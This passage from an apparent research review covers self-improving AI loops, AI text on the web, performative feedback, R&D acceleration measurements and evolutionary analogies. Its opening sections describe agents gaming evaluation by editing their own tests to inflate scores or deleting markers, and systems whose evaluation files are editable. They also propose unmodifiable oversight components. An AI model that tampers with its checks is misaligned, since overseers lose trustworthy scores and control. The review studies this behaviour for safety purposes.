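If a fixed meta agent limits improvement, adding another program to improve it only moves the limit up a level. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for putting the meta agent and the agent it modifies in one editable program. The meta agent can then rewrite the procedure for making changes, but this solution is harder to apply to the standard for judging which changes count as improvements.

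Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current function. Suppose the current function counts only how many tests a program passes. The machine could start valuing readable code if it proved that this would lead to more passed tests, but not for the sake of readability itself. Under this rule, a system can find better ways to pursue its original goal but cannot correct a mistake in that goal.

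A system can still improve how accurately it measures progress towards a fixed goal. If an agent solves half of all tasks of a given kind, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on a test with 60 tasks and about 3.5 on one with 200. Switching to the longer test gives a more precise estimate of the same ability. J-Zero's Judge also improved during training, but it relied on the researchers' assumptions about which of two answers should be better.

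Letting the new standard judge itself is circular. A test that gives every program full marks would rate itself and every program that uses it as perfect. If agents in an archive could edit their own tests, an agent that scores 40% could raise its score to 100% without getting any better, and the selection rule would favour it as a parent. The agent that deleted its markers did something similar, although it could not edit the checker.

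Protecting the evaluation therefore means protecting everything it depends on, including logs, data and the software that runs the tests. Not all projects do this. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent edits both itself and a second agent that designs optimisation algorithms. The paper lists the evaluation procedure among the editable files. It does not report that the agents tampered with the procedure, but scores from such a system are hard to trust unless an untouched copy of the tests confirms them.

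A system with a protected standard can still be unsafe if the standard leaves out something important. An agent selected only for coding scores could become less secure or harder to understand without losing any points. A paper-review agent rewarded for matching past decisions may also learn the reviewers' biases. Schmidhuber describes a more extreme case where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever. His machine might then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, because it no longer needs that software to maximize its reward.

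Safety and open-endedness are in tension here. A fixed standard makes gaming easier to detect but may eventually stop rewarding anything new, and if the system can freely change the standard, it is no longer constrained by it. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system a part it cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. People could also revise the standard between runs, so that it changes without the system controlling it. The loop would then no longer be closed, and its progress would depend partly on how well people can judge programs they did not write.

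## How deployed models shape the data, users and research behind their successors

In the laboratory, researchers can choose what each generation of a model learns from. After release, a model's output also reaches the web, its users and the people who build the next model. Nobody can rerun these wider feedback loops with one part changed, so most of the evidence comes from samples of the web, usage records and AI companies' measurements of their own work.

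### How much of the web comes from models

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first stored between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a detector of AI-written text. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as written or edited with AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

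Other estimates differ widely, partly because they count different pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only new articles and counts those that AI mostly wrote. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled old and new English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used more than 5 million pages in all languages from the same archive.

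| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, since early 2025 | about 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
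| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages among them | 33% |

The two Pew figures are consistent if about 29% of the pages are newer than ChatGPT, since 35% of 29% is about 10%. This check is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English-language pages is harder to explain, because both teams used the same detector. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They also corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true share is

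(f − e)/(s − e)

Estimates of how much text is AI-written depend a good deal on how often detectors miss it, which researchers can measure only on texts whose origin they know. Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it catches 90% of AI-written pages, their true share is about 10%. If it catches only half, their true share is about 18%.

The growth of AI text on the web is clearer than its current share. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The growth came mostly from small, poorly connected sites. About 12% of pages on the most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, contained such text, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones. The share was about 6% on American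 government and university domains.

AI-written pages also differ from other pages in ways that could matter for training. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were about a third more similar to one another in meaning and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment, but found no significant link between the spread of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. Some of the extra similarity in meaning may come from who uses AI, since pages from shops selling similar products would resemble one another whoever wrote them.

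### Filtering AI text and using it

Developers can use a detector to filter AI text out of a training set. If 24 of every 100 pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of human pages, about 3% of the remaining pages are AI-written. If it catches only half of the AI-written pages, about 14% of the remaining pages are AI-written. Developers can also favour well-connected sites, but this would remove many small human-written ones, which contain much of the rare material that repeated training on AI text loses first.

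Many developers want some AI text, such as the rephrased web pages mentioned in the first section, if they know where it came from. A developer who has a model generate text can choose the sources, vary the instructions and check the results. Web text has no labels showing its origin, so the developer has to guess which pages a model wrote and whether anyone checked them.

If a third to a half of new text is AI-written, the web is loosely comparable to Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian loop as it approaches the halfway point, where old errors started to determine the speed of convergence. The comparison is loose partly because people choose which model outputs to publish, and often edit them, so publication acts as a weak verifier. The text also comes from many different models. Dolezal and colleagues note that nobody knows whether models degrade as readily on one another's output as on their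 own. They expect any effect mainly in pretraining, because later stages mostly use newly generated data or feedback from tasks.

### Users who adapt to the model

A model can change its successor's training data even if nobody copies its text, because people adapt to it. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives this kind of loop a general form. Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that the world produces after the developer deploys the model. Retraining then follows the rule

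θ(t+1) = the weights that minimise the loss on D(θ(t))

Ordinary machine learning treats the data distribution D as fixed, but here each model learns from data that its predecessor has influenced. A stable point is a fixed point of this retraining process, where the model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces.

Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to write answers of the length users want. New users want 100 words, and existing users want an extra ε words for every word in the answers they are used to. If θ(t) is the length of the answers after t rounds of retraining, then θ(t+1) = 100 + εθ(t).

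| Response ε | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | approaches 200 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 220 | 364 | 537 | grows without limit |

The distance from the stable point is multiplied by ε each generation, so the loop converges if ε is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1. In practice, users would lose patience with very long answers, so a strong response would push the length up only until the response weakened.

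*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, gives the general condition as ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the weights change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the weights and the data. With squared error in the example above, γ and β are equal, so the condition is again ε < 1. The guarantee requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which large neural networks do not have, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

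Retraining can also oscillate. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction*, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although the best choice is to stay at 1/2. Keeping old data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on stored data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems.

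The length example shows when this works. Suppose ε is −1.2, so that users react against whatever they get. Over the next three rounds, an error of 10 words becomes −12, 14.4 and −17.3. If the developer trains on the average of the two latest rounds instead, the errors that follow 10 and −12 are 1.2, 6.5, −4.6 and −1.1, and they keep shrinking. But if ε is +1.2, the loop still diverges, because the old and new errors have the same sign and averaging doesn't cancel them.

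Even a stable loop may settle somewhere undesirable. When its answers are 200 words long, the assistant in the first example predicts its users' preferences perfectly, but only because earlier versions taught them to expect long answers. The same could happen with flattery if users come to expect praise, especially when preference training starts from the previous model's weights. That kind of training amplified some traits in experiments by Roe and colleagues.

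### Beliefs that return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, applies this concern to people's beliefs. They define lock-in as a population becoming confident in false beliefs because of a feedback loop in which people learn from a language model and the model learns from them. In their mathematical model, the two main causes of lock-in are this loop and people's excessive trust in the language model.

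People who trust a model that repeats their own views can become more confident without learning anything new. In a simplified example, everyone thinks a claim is 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A model learns this from their writing and repeats it. If people treat the model's answer as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. The next model learns the stronger belief, and two more rounds raise it to 84% and then 96%. People who understood that the model was only repeating them would stay at 60%.

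If the claim is false, changing people's minds has also become harder. At first, evidence favouring the other side by more than 1.5 to 1 would make them doubt it, but after three rounds the ratio would have to exceed 25 to 1.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a feedback loop reduced the diversity of knowledge and values before lock-in was complete. They then looked for such a loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions. They describe this as partial support for their hypothesis.

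The conversation data are stronger evidence that diversity fell than that people became locked in. A new model version can attract different users or lead existing users to bring different tasks, and either would change the range of concepts in conversations. People may also ask about fewer things without believing anything false. A stronger test would track the same people's beliefs over time and compare them with the beliefs of people who used the model less.

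### Three companies' measurements

Models also help build their successors. Three AI developers have published estimates of how much this speeds up their research, but the estimates measure different things.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

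METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the contributions to the extra speed simply add together, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate.

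METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

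OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

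OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks staff delegated, not only from better agents. Its overall results also rose less dramatically. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, compares OpenAI's internal version of a capability index with the original maintained by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

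Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration of its research overall. Its index of 92 tests has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). This 30% increase in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from no change to a substantial increase. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that prompted the report, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

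| Company | What was measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Relative growth of a benchmark index | 1 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without help | 23% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Monthly growth of a benchmark index | 0.091 | 0.118, not significant |

The reports do not contradict one another. Agents can complete twice as many tasks without doubling the speed of research if people still have to do the slowest parts. The companies also use AI differently, so a speed-up at one may not appear at the others.

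In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he credited AI's help in developing AI for faster releases and better performance. The interview gave no figure for the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out. His account may reflect newer models or data, but without a measurement it is weaker evidence than the October report.

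### Why AI-written code is a poor measure

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to the speed of research. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote more than 75% of production code while the company saw no significant acceleration overall. People still had to intervene in about 88% of code changes.

In a July note, METR (2026) examined a claim by Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. One way to convert this into research output is the formula

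output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times as much research. If coding had taken a quarter of their time, the answer would be 1.7.

The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If every project instead needed fixed amounts of both, and each used to take half of the researchers' time, even instantaneous coding would let them complete only twice as many projects. Kwa, who developed the calculation, observes that the amount of code could not rise much either under this strict bottleneck. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean that the bottleneck is not strict, or that much of the extra code does not contribute to finished research.

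The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before. This may be wrong, since the agents in SlopCodeBench wrote increasingly redundant code. In a survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, an engineer who builds ten charts in the time one used to take has not learned ten times as much from the experiment.

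### When faster research would run away

A doubling of speed could be a single step or the start of a runaway process. A simple growth model shows the difference:

dA/dt = cA^k

A is the capability of AI systems, the left side is how fast it rises, c sets the initial speed, and k measures how strongly current capability affects further progress. If k is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. The table starts at A = 1 with c = 0.5 per year.

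| k | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite |

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI may be adding more capability each year. When k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When k is above 1, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. No real system can reach infinity, so this result means only that something outside the equation must eventually stop the growth.

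The value of k depends on a contest between better researchers and harder problems. Suppose the amount of AI labour is proportional to A, and research output is labour^b × computing power^(1−b). Suppose also that each time A doubles, a further 1% improvement takes 2^d times as much research. With fixed computing power,

k = 1 + b − d

If b is 0.5 and d is 0.7, k is 0.8 and progress slows in relative terms. If computing power also grows in proportion to A, perhaps because revenue from better models pays for more chips, the whole research input grows with A. In that case k is 2 − d, or 1.3, and progress keeps speeding up in relative terms. Whether AI can substitute for experiments, and how fast companies can build data centres, may therefore matter as much as how capable the models become.

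As AI takes over some research tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones that are hardest to automate, and those tasks then limit progress. In a September post, OpenAI said it expects these bottlenecks to grow in importance. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the record does not show how much the AI agents contributed.

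METR has a somewhat different view. It reports no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, according to extracts that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

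The public measurements are not enough to determine k, partly because its value depends on the scale. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and every 10 points correspond to a doubling in some other measure of ability. The index then grows linearly while the other measure grows exponentially. A short record also fits many curves. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, it compared straight lines, lines with a break, and several kinds of accelerating curve. If an index that rose by 10 points a year now rises by 20 and stays at that rate, AI has caused a single large speedup, whereas a runaway process would require the rate to keep rising.

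In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts of runaway progress rely on benchmarks that favour neat tasks with clear answers. Using records from OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents' ability to do real work has grown much more slowly than those forecasts predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario projected.

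This is a good objection to extending benchmark trends directly to the workplace, and METR accepts that the Anthropic index it used for its estimate has a similar weakness. But growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing down. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, and the figures could also understate the gain if staff delegated harder work as the agents improved. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the strongest evidence of acceleration, because Anthropic has published less data.

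### Faster progress and open-ended progress

Research can speed up and still run out of things to find. If a method allows only 100 useful improvements, finding them twice as fast exhausts them in half the time. The growth model leaves out this possibility because it treats k as constant and puts no ceiling on A. With a ceiling, early growth can still look exponential or runaway.

The argument that a model degrades by copying its own output applies only weakly to the research loop at these companies, because researchers still choose the goals and supply most of the main ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports that staff working on later training and safety attributed all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions. According to McCandlish, METR concluded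 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

New hardware and test results also enter the loop. A training run can show that a promising idea fails, which neither the researcher nor the model could easily have worked out in advance. Unlike the hyperagents, which rewrote their code around a fixed language model, these companies also replace the model with one trained with more computing power. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of what a closed loop could do.

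It also leaves open whether the wider loop, which includes people and hardware, is producing new kinds of ideas or finding familiar improvements faster. A benchmark index cannot distinguish the two. Records of where ideas came from would be more useful, particularly if they showed that a model's idea had started a line of research that later models and people built on.

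## How far biological evolution is a guide

Fossils and genomes give biologists a partial record of life's ancestry, but biologists still disagree about whether evolution tends to make organisms more complex. This matters for AI systems trained on their own outputs because people often cite evolution as proof that a simple process can keep producing new and more complex things.

### Driven and passive trends

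The most complex organisms alive today are much more complex than the first cells, and two processes could explain this. In a driven trend, lineages become more complex more often than they become simpler. In a passive trend, both changes are equally likely, but no organism can be simpler than some minimum, so a group that starts at the minimum can only spread towards greater complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life as a whole shows a passive trend. He compared it to a drunkard staggering beside a wall, who gets further from the wall on average only because he can't walk through it.

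A few lines of Python simulate the passive case:

```python
import random
x = [0] * 1000
for step in range(10_000):
    x = [max(0, v + random.choice([-1, 1])) for v in x]
print(sum(x) / 1000, max(x), x.count(0))
```

Each of 1,000 lineages starts at a complexity of 0, the minimum, and moves up or down by one at each step with equal probability. A step below 0 has no effect. The table gives typical results.

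| Steps | Mean | Maximum | Lineages at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 33 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 107 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 339 | 8 |

The mean and the maximum keep rising even when lineages have no bias toward moving up. Zero remains the most common value, much as bacteria remain abundant. The mean grows only with the square root of time, so each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. If every lineage instead has a 60% chance of moving up at each step, the mean after 10,000 steps is about 2,000, and even the simplest lineage is at about 1,700.

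Biologists have three standard tests for telling the two kinds of trend apart. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, describes the first two:

- Minimum: if the simplest members of a growing group become more complex, the trend is probably driven. A constant minimum fits either kind, because a weak drive can leave some lineages near the floor.
- Ancestors and descendants: in a passive trend, descendants are more complex than their ancestors about half the time. The test has to use lineages well above the floor, since those at the floor can only go up.
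- Subgroups: a passive trend gives the whole group a long tail of complex members, but a subgroup far from the floor should spread evenly in both directions. If the subgroup has the same long tail, something is probably driving it.

McShea measures complexity by the number of different kinds of parts or interactions, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. For animals as a whole, he found good evidence only of an early rise in the number of cell types. The complexity of backbones seemed to follow a passive trend, in which the minimum stayed stable and descendants showed no bias toward being more or less complex than their ancestors. In arthropods, the minimum number of limb types rose for a while, which suggests a drive toward complexity, but the maximum later stopped rising even as the group diversified. He concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

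Later results also depend on what researchers measure. Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020) applied all three tests to 91 genomes in *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*. On one measure of how varied the regions of a genome are, 36 descendants scored higher than their ancestors and 2 scored lower. On a closely related measure, 15 scored higher and 15 lower. For mammal backbones, *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* points mainly to passive processes, whereas *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* rejects both a random walk and a long-term drive.

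The same caution applies to AI systems that keep an archive of variants, because the best score in a growing archive tends to rise even if the typical edit doesn't improve the score. Comparing each variant with its parent would show whether edits tend to help.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

Experiments with bacteria can show what would happen if evolution ran again, which fossils cannot. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations (2^6.6 ≈ 100). They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later make bacteria compete against their ancestors.

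Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, used such competitions to test whether fitness has a limit when the environment stays the same. They define fitness as the ratio of two strains' growth rates in a shared flask. Two formulas fitted the first 50,000 generations reasonably well:

- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which never exceeds 1.7007.
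- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which has no limit.

| Generation | Hyperbolic | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbolic formula predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The nine populations researchers could still measure this way gained 5.1% on average. This is strong evidence against the limit in the hyperbolic formula, though it can't rule out a higher limit. Under the power law, fitness never stops rising but the rise becomes very slow, with each tenfold increase in time raising it by about 24%.

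The bacteria's higher fitness means that they outcompete their ancestor under the conditions of the experiment. They have not necessarily become more complex, or even better at growing by themselves. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask.

The experiment also produced one striking innovation. The liquid contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years. The bacteria that could use citrate took over the population and then diversified. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 30 years. Leon and colleagues conclude that the innovation depended on the population remaining able to adapt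 until competition eased.

The mutations may not be so rare. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that when citrate was the only source of carbon, bacteria that could use it appeared within 12 to 100 generations, through the same type of genetic change as in the LTEE. How long an innovation takes therefore depends heavily on what the environment rewards. But rewarding a function directly is not always enough. Avida's populations evolved their hardest function only when simpler ones were also rewarded.

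### Where the arithmetic is identical

The table compares the parts of biological evolution with their nearest counterparts in AI loops.

| Part | Living populations | AI loops |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly random mutation and recombination | Random sampling, plus changes that models or people design |
| Inheritance | Mostly genes from one or two parents | Data, weights and code from any number of sources |
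| Selection | Survival and reproduction | Test scores, developers' decisions and users' preferences |
| Population | Often millions or more | Huge numbers of texts, but few frontier models |
| Environment | Other organisms create part of it | Earlier models create part of it, and people most of it |

Genetic drift is the closest biological match to the loss of variety from finite sampling. Population geneticists study drift with the Wright-Fisher model, which has no selection or mutation. *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* describes how each new generation of gene copies arises by random draws, with replacement, from the previous one.

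The new share p′ equals p on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* gives this as pq/(2n), where q is 1 − p and each of n individuals carries two copies. A common measure of genetic diversity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random draws from the population give different variants. Because the average of p′² is p² + p(1 − p)/N,

E[2p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 1/N) × 2p(1 − p)

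The variance of the self-trained bell curve shrank by the same factor, with the number of samples in place of the number of gene copies. If one gene variant counts as 1 and the other as 0, the variance of the data is p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of the first variant. Both calculations therefore describe how variance shrinks when each generation is a finite sample of the last.

Fresh data act like migration into a population. If, on average, one in 100 copies comes from an unchanging outside population, diversity in a population of 100 copies settles at about two thirds of the outside level instead of falling to zero. With ten in 100, it settles at about 95%. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports this effect in a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous two, where fresh data replace lost rare words.

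Real neural networks depart from pure drift because they don't copy frequencies exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their behavior as Wright-Fisher drift plus a measurable bias. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, the small language model OPT-125m lost more rare words than drift predicts in the first copy and fewer in later copies. The analogy with drift is also looser for images. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) notes that images vary almost continuously, so no output disappears for good as a gene variant can.

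### Where the comparison fails

In biology, mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. An agent that edits its own code can read a record of its failures and propose a remedy. If one in a million possible edits is useful, random search needs about a million tries on average to find it, but a model that proposes a useful one 1% of the time needs about 100. Informed variation therefore speeds up the search, but it risks missing useful edits that the model never proposes.

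Accidental copying errors contribute little to AI development because computers can copy weights exactly. Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn. A copy of a finetuned model has everything the original learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strength or skill their parent acquired. Improvements also spread between lineages when one company adopts another's method or trains on another model's output. Bacteria exchange genes too, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the more freely innovations spread, the less useful it is to think of separate lineages competing. Such sharing often helps a loop, because it can combine discoveries that would otherwise stay separate.

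There are so few frontier models that natural selection without foresight would work poorly on them. Suppose five designs compete and each new model copies a randomly chosen predecessor, but one design is 10% more likely to be copied. By a standard approximation, this design has about a 29% chance of eventually replacing the rest, compared with 20% if it had no advantage. In a population of 1,000, the same advantage raises a single design's chance from 0.1% to about 18%. Developers make up for small numbers by testing designs before they copy them and by running many smaller experiments.

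Developers also decide what counts as success, and a few companies control whether a frontier model has successors. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce. A wild population has no breeder who can change the goal or stop the process.

### New niches and new kinds of individual

Niche construction may be one reason biological evolution has kept producing new things for so long. Organisms change their environment, and this changes what evolution favours. Moya and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, which released oxygen that transformed the planet about 2.3 billion years ago and made complex multicellular life possible.

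An AI equivalent would have to produce artifacts that make new tasks possible for later ones, not just alter the data that later models learn from. For example, a model could invent a programming language, other models could write useful programs in it, and those programs could create a need for tools that would have been pointless before. Researchers could test this by removing the language and checking whether the later artifacts lose their value. The spread of AI text on the web changes the environment but doesn't obviously meet this standard, since a page can be new without making any new task possible.

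The other candidate is major transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed several, including the joining of genes into chromosomes, the origin of cells with a nucleus, multicellular life and human language. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that change how life stores and transmits information from those that also create a higher-level unit of selection. In a multicellular animal, for example, most cells leave descendants only by helping the whole body reproduce.

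A team of AI agents would be a new individual in this sense only if whole teams produced new teams, passed on their differences and competed as units. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) similarly objects to treating human societies as new individuals, because they typically don't reproduce as groups. Hyperagents, which copy a task agent and a meta agent together, come somewhat closer. But people joined the two parts, and when researchers transferred the meta agent to a new domain, it worked almost as well without the task agent.

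Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, suggest that a transition should change what can evolve afterwards, a criterion that is easier to apply to AI. A new architecture would qualify if it led to kinds of artifact that the old one could not reach even with far more computing power, but not if it only reached the same artifacts faster.

Niche construction has better experimental support as a cause of continued novelty. For instance, adding a parasite to Tierra preserved more of the host populations. But complexity plateaued in Sharma's Genesis when organisms could only create niches, so niche construction is probably not sufficient. Major transitions might remove limits that niches cannot, such as a fixed way of encoding organisms. However, the evidence for their role is mostly historical, and McShea objects that the usual list of transitions is based on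 no consistent standard of complexity except closeness to humans.

### Culture as a closer comparison

Cultural evolution resembles AI loops in several ways that biological evolution does not. People pass on what they have learned, combine ideas from many sources and change things on purpose. Language models also learn directly from the products of human culture. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that selection can act on cultural traits as well as on individuals. A useful prompt could spread this way among AI agents without any change to a model's weights.

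A model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich shows how a culture can improve even though most copies are worse than the original. N learners all copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Average skill then changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 10 loses about 2.1 units of skill per generation, a group of 100 gains 0.2 and a group of 1,000 gains 2.5. A larger group is more likely to include someone who happens to surpass the original.

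This works much like generating many answers and training on the best one. Both need a verifier, which here means that learners have to know who is most skilled. But Henrich's formula keeps β constant, whereas training on selected outputs often reduces their variety. If β fell from 1 to 0.5, even the group of 1,000 would lose skill.

Copying causes another problem when the world changes. Another anthropologist, Alan Rogers, showed that copying helps only while enough people still learn things for themselves, because knowledge that everyone copies goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* finds that its simple word model, which assumes a fixed world, shows Henrich's kind of loss but not Rogers' problem. Models that learn about current events could show both.

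Culture is therefore a better guide than biological evolution to how improvements spread between models and why collective knowledge can grow. But it is no closer to a closed loop, because people constantly test ideas against the world and can decide that a different problem is worth solving.

### Whether evolution proves that open-endedness is possible

Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced eyes, brains and language, so a process doesn't need an intelligent designer to create complicated things. Some people conclude that a suitable program could do the same indefinitely. Gould's view that the trend toward complexity is passive does not refute this, since a passive trend can continue without an upper limit, as the simulation shows.

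The record of life on Earth is finite, however, so it can only support the claim that evolution stays open-ended for a long time. It may also be unrepresentative, because anyone who asks whether evolution is open-ended must live on a planet where it produced intelligent observers, even if it stalls almost everywhere else.

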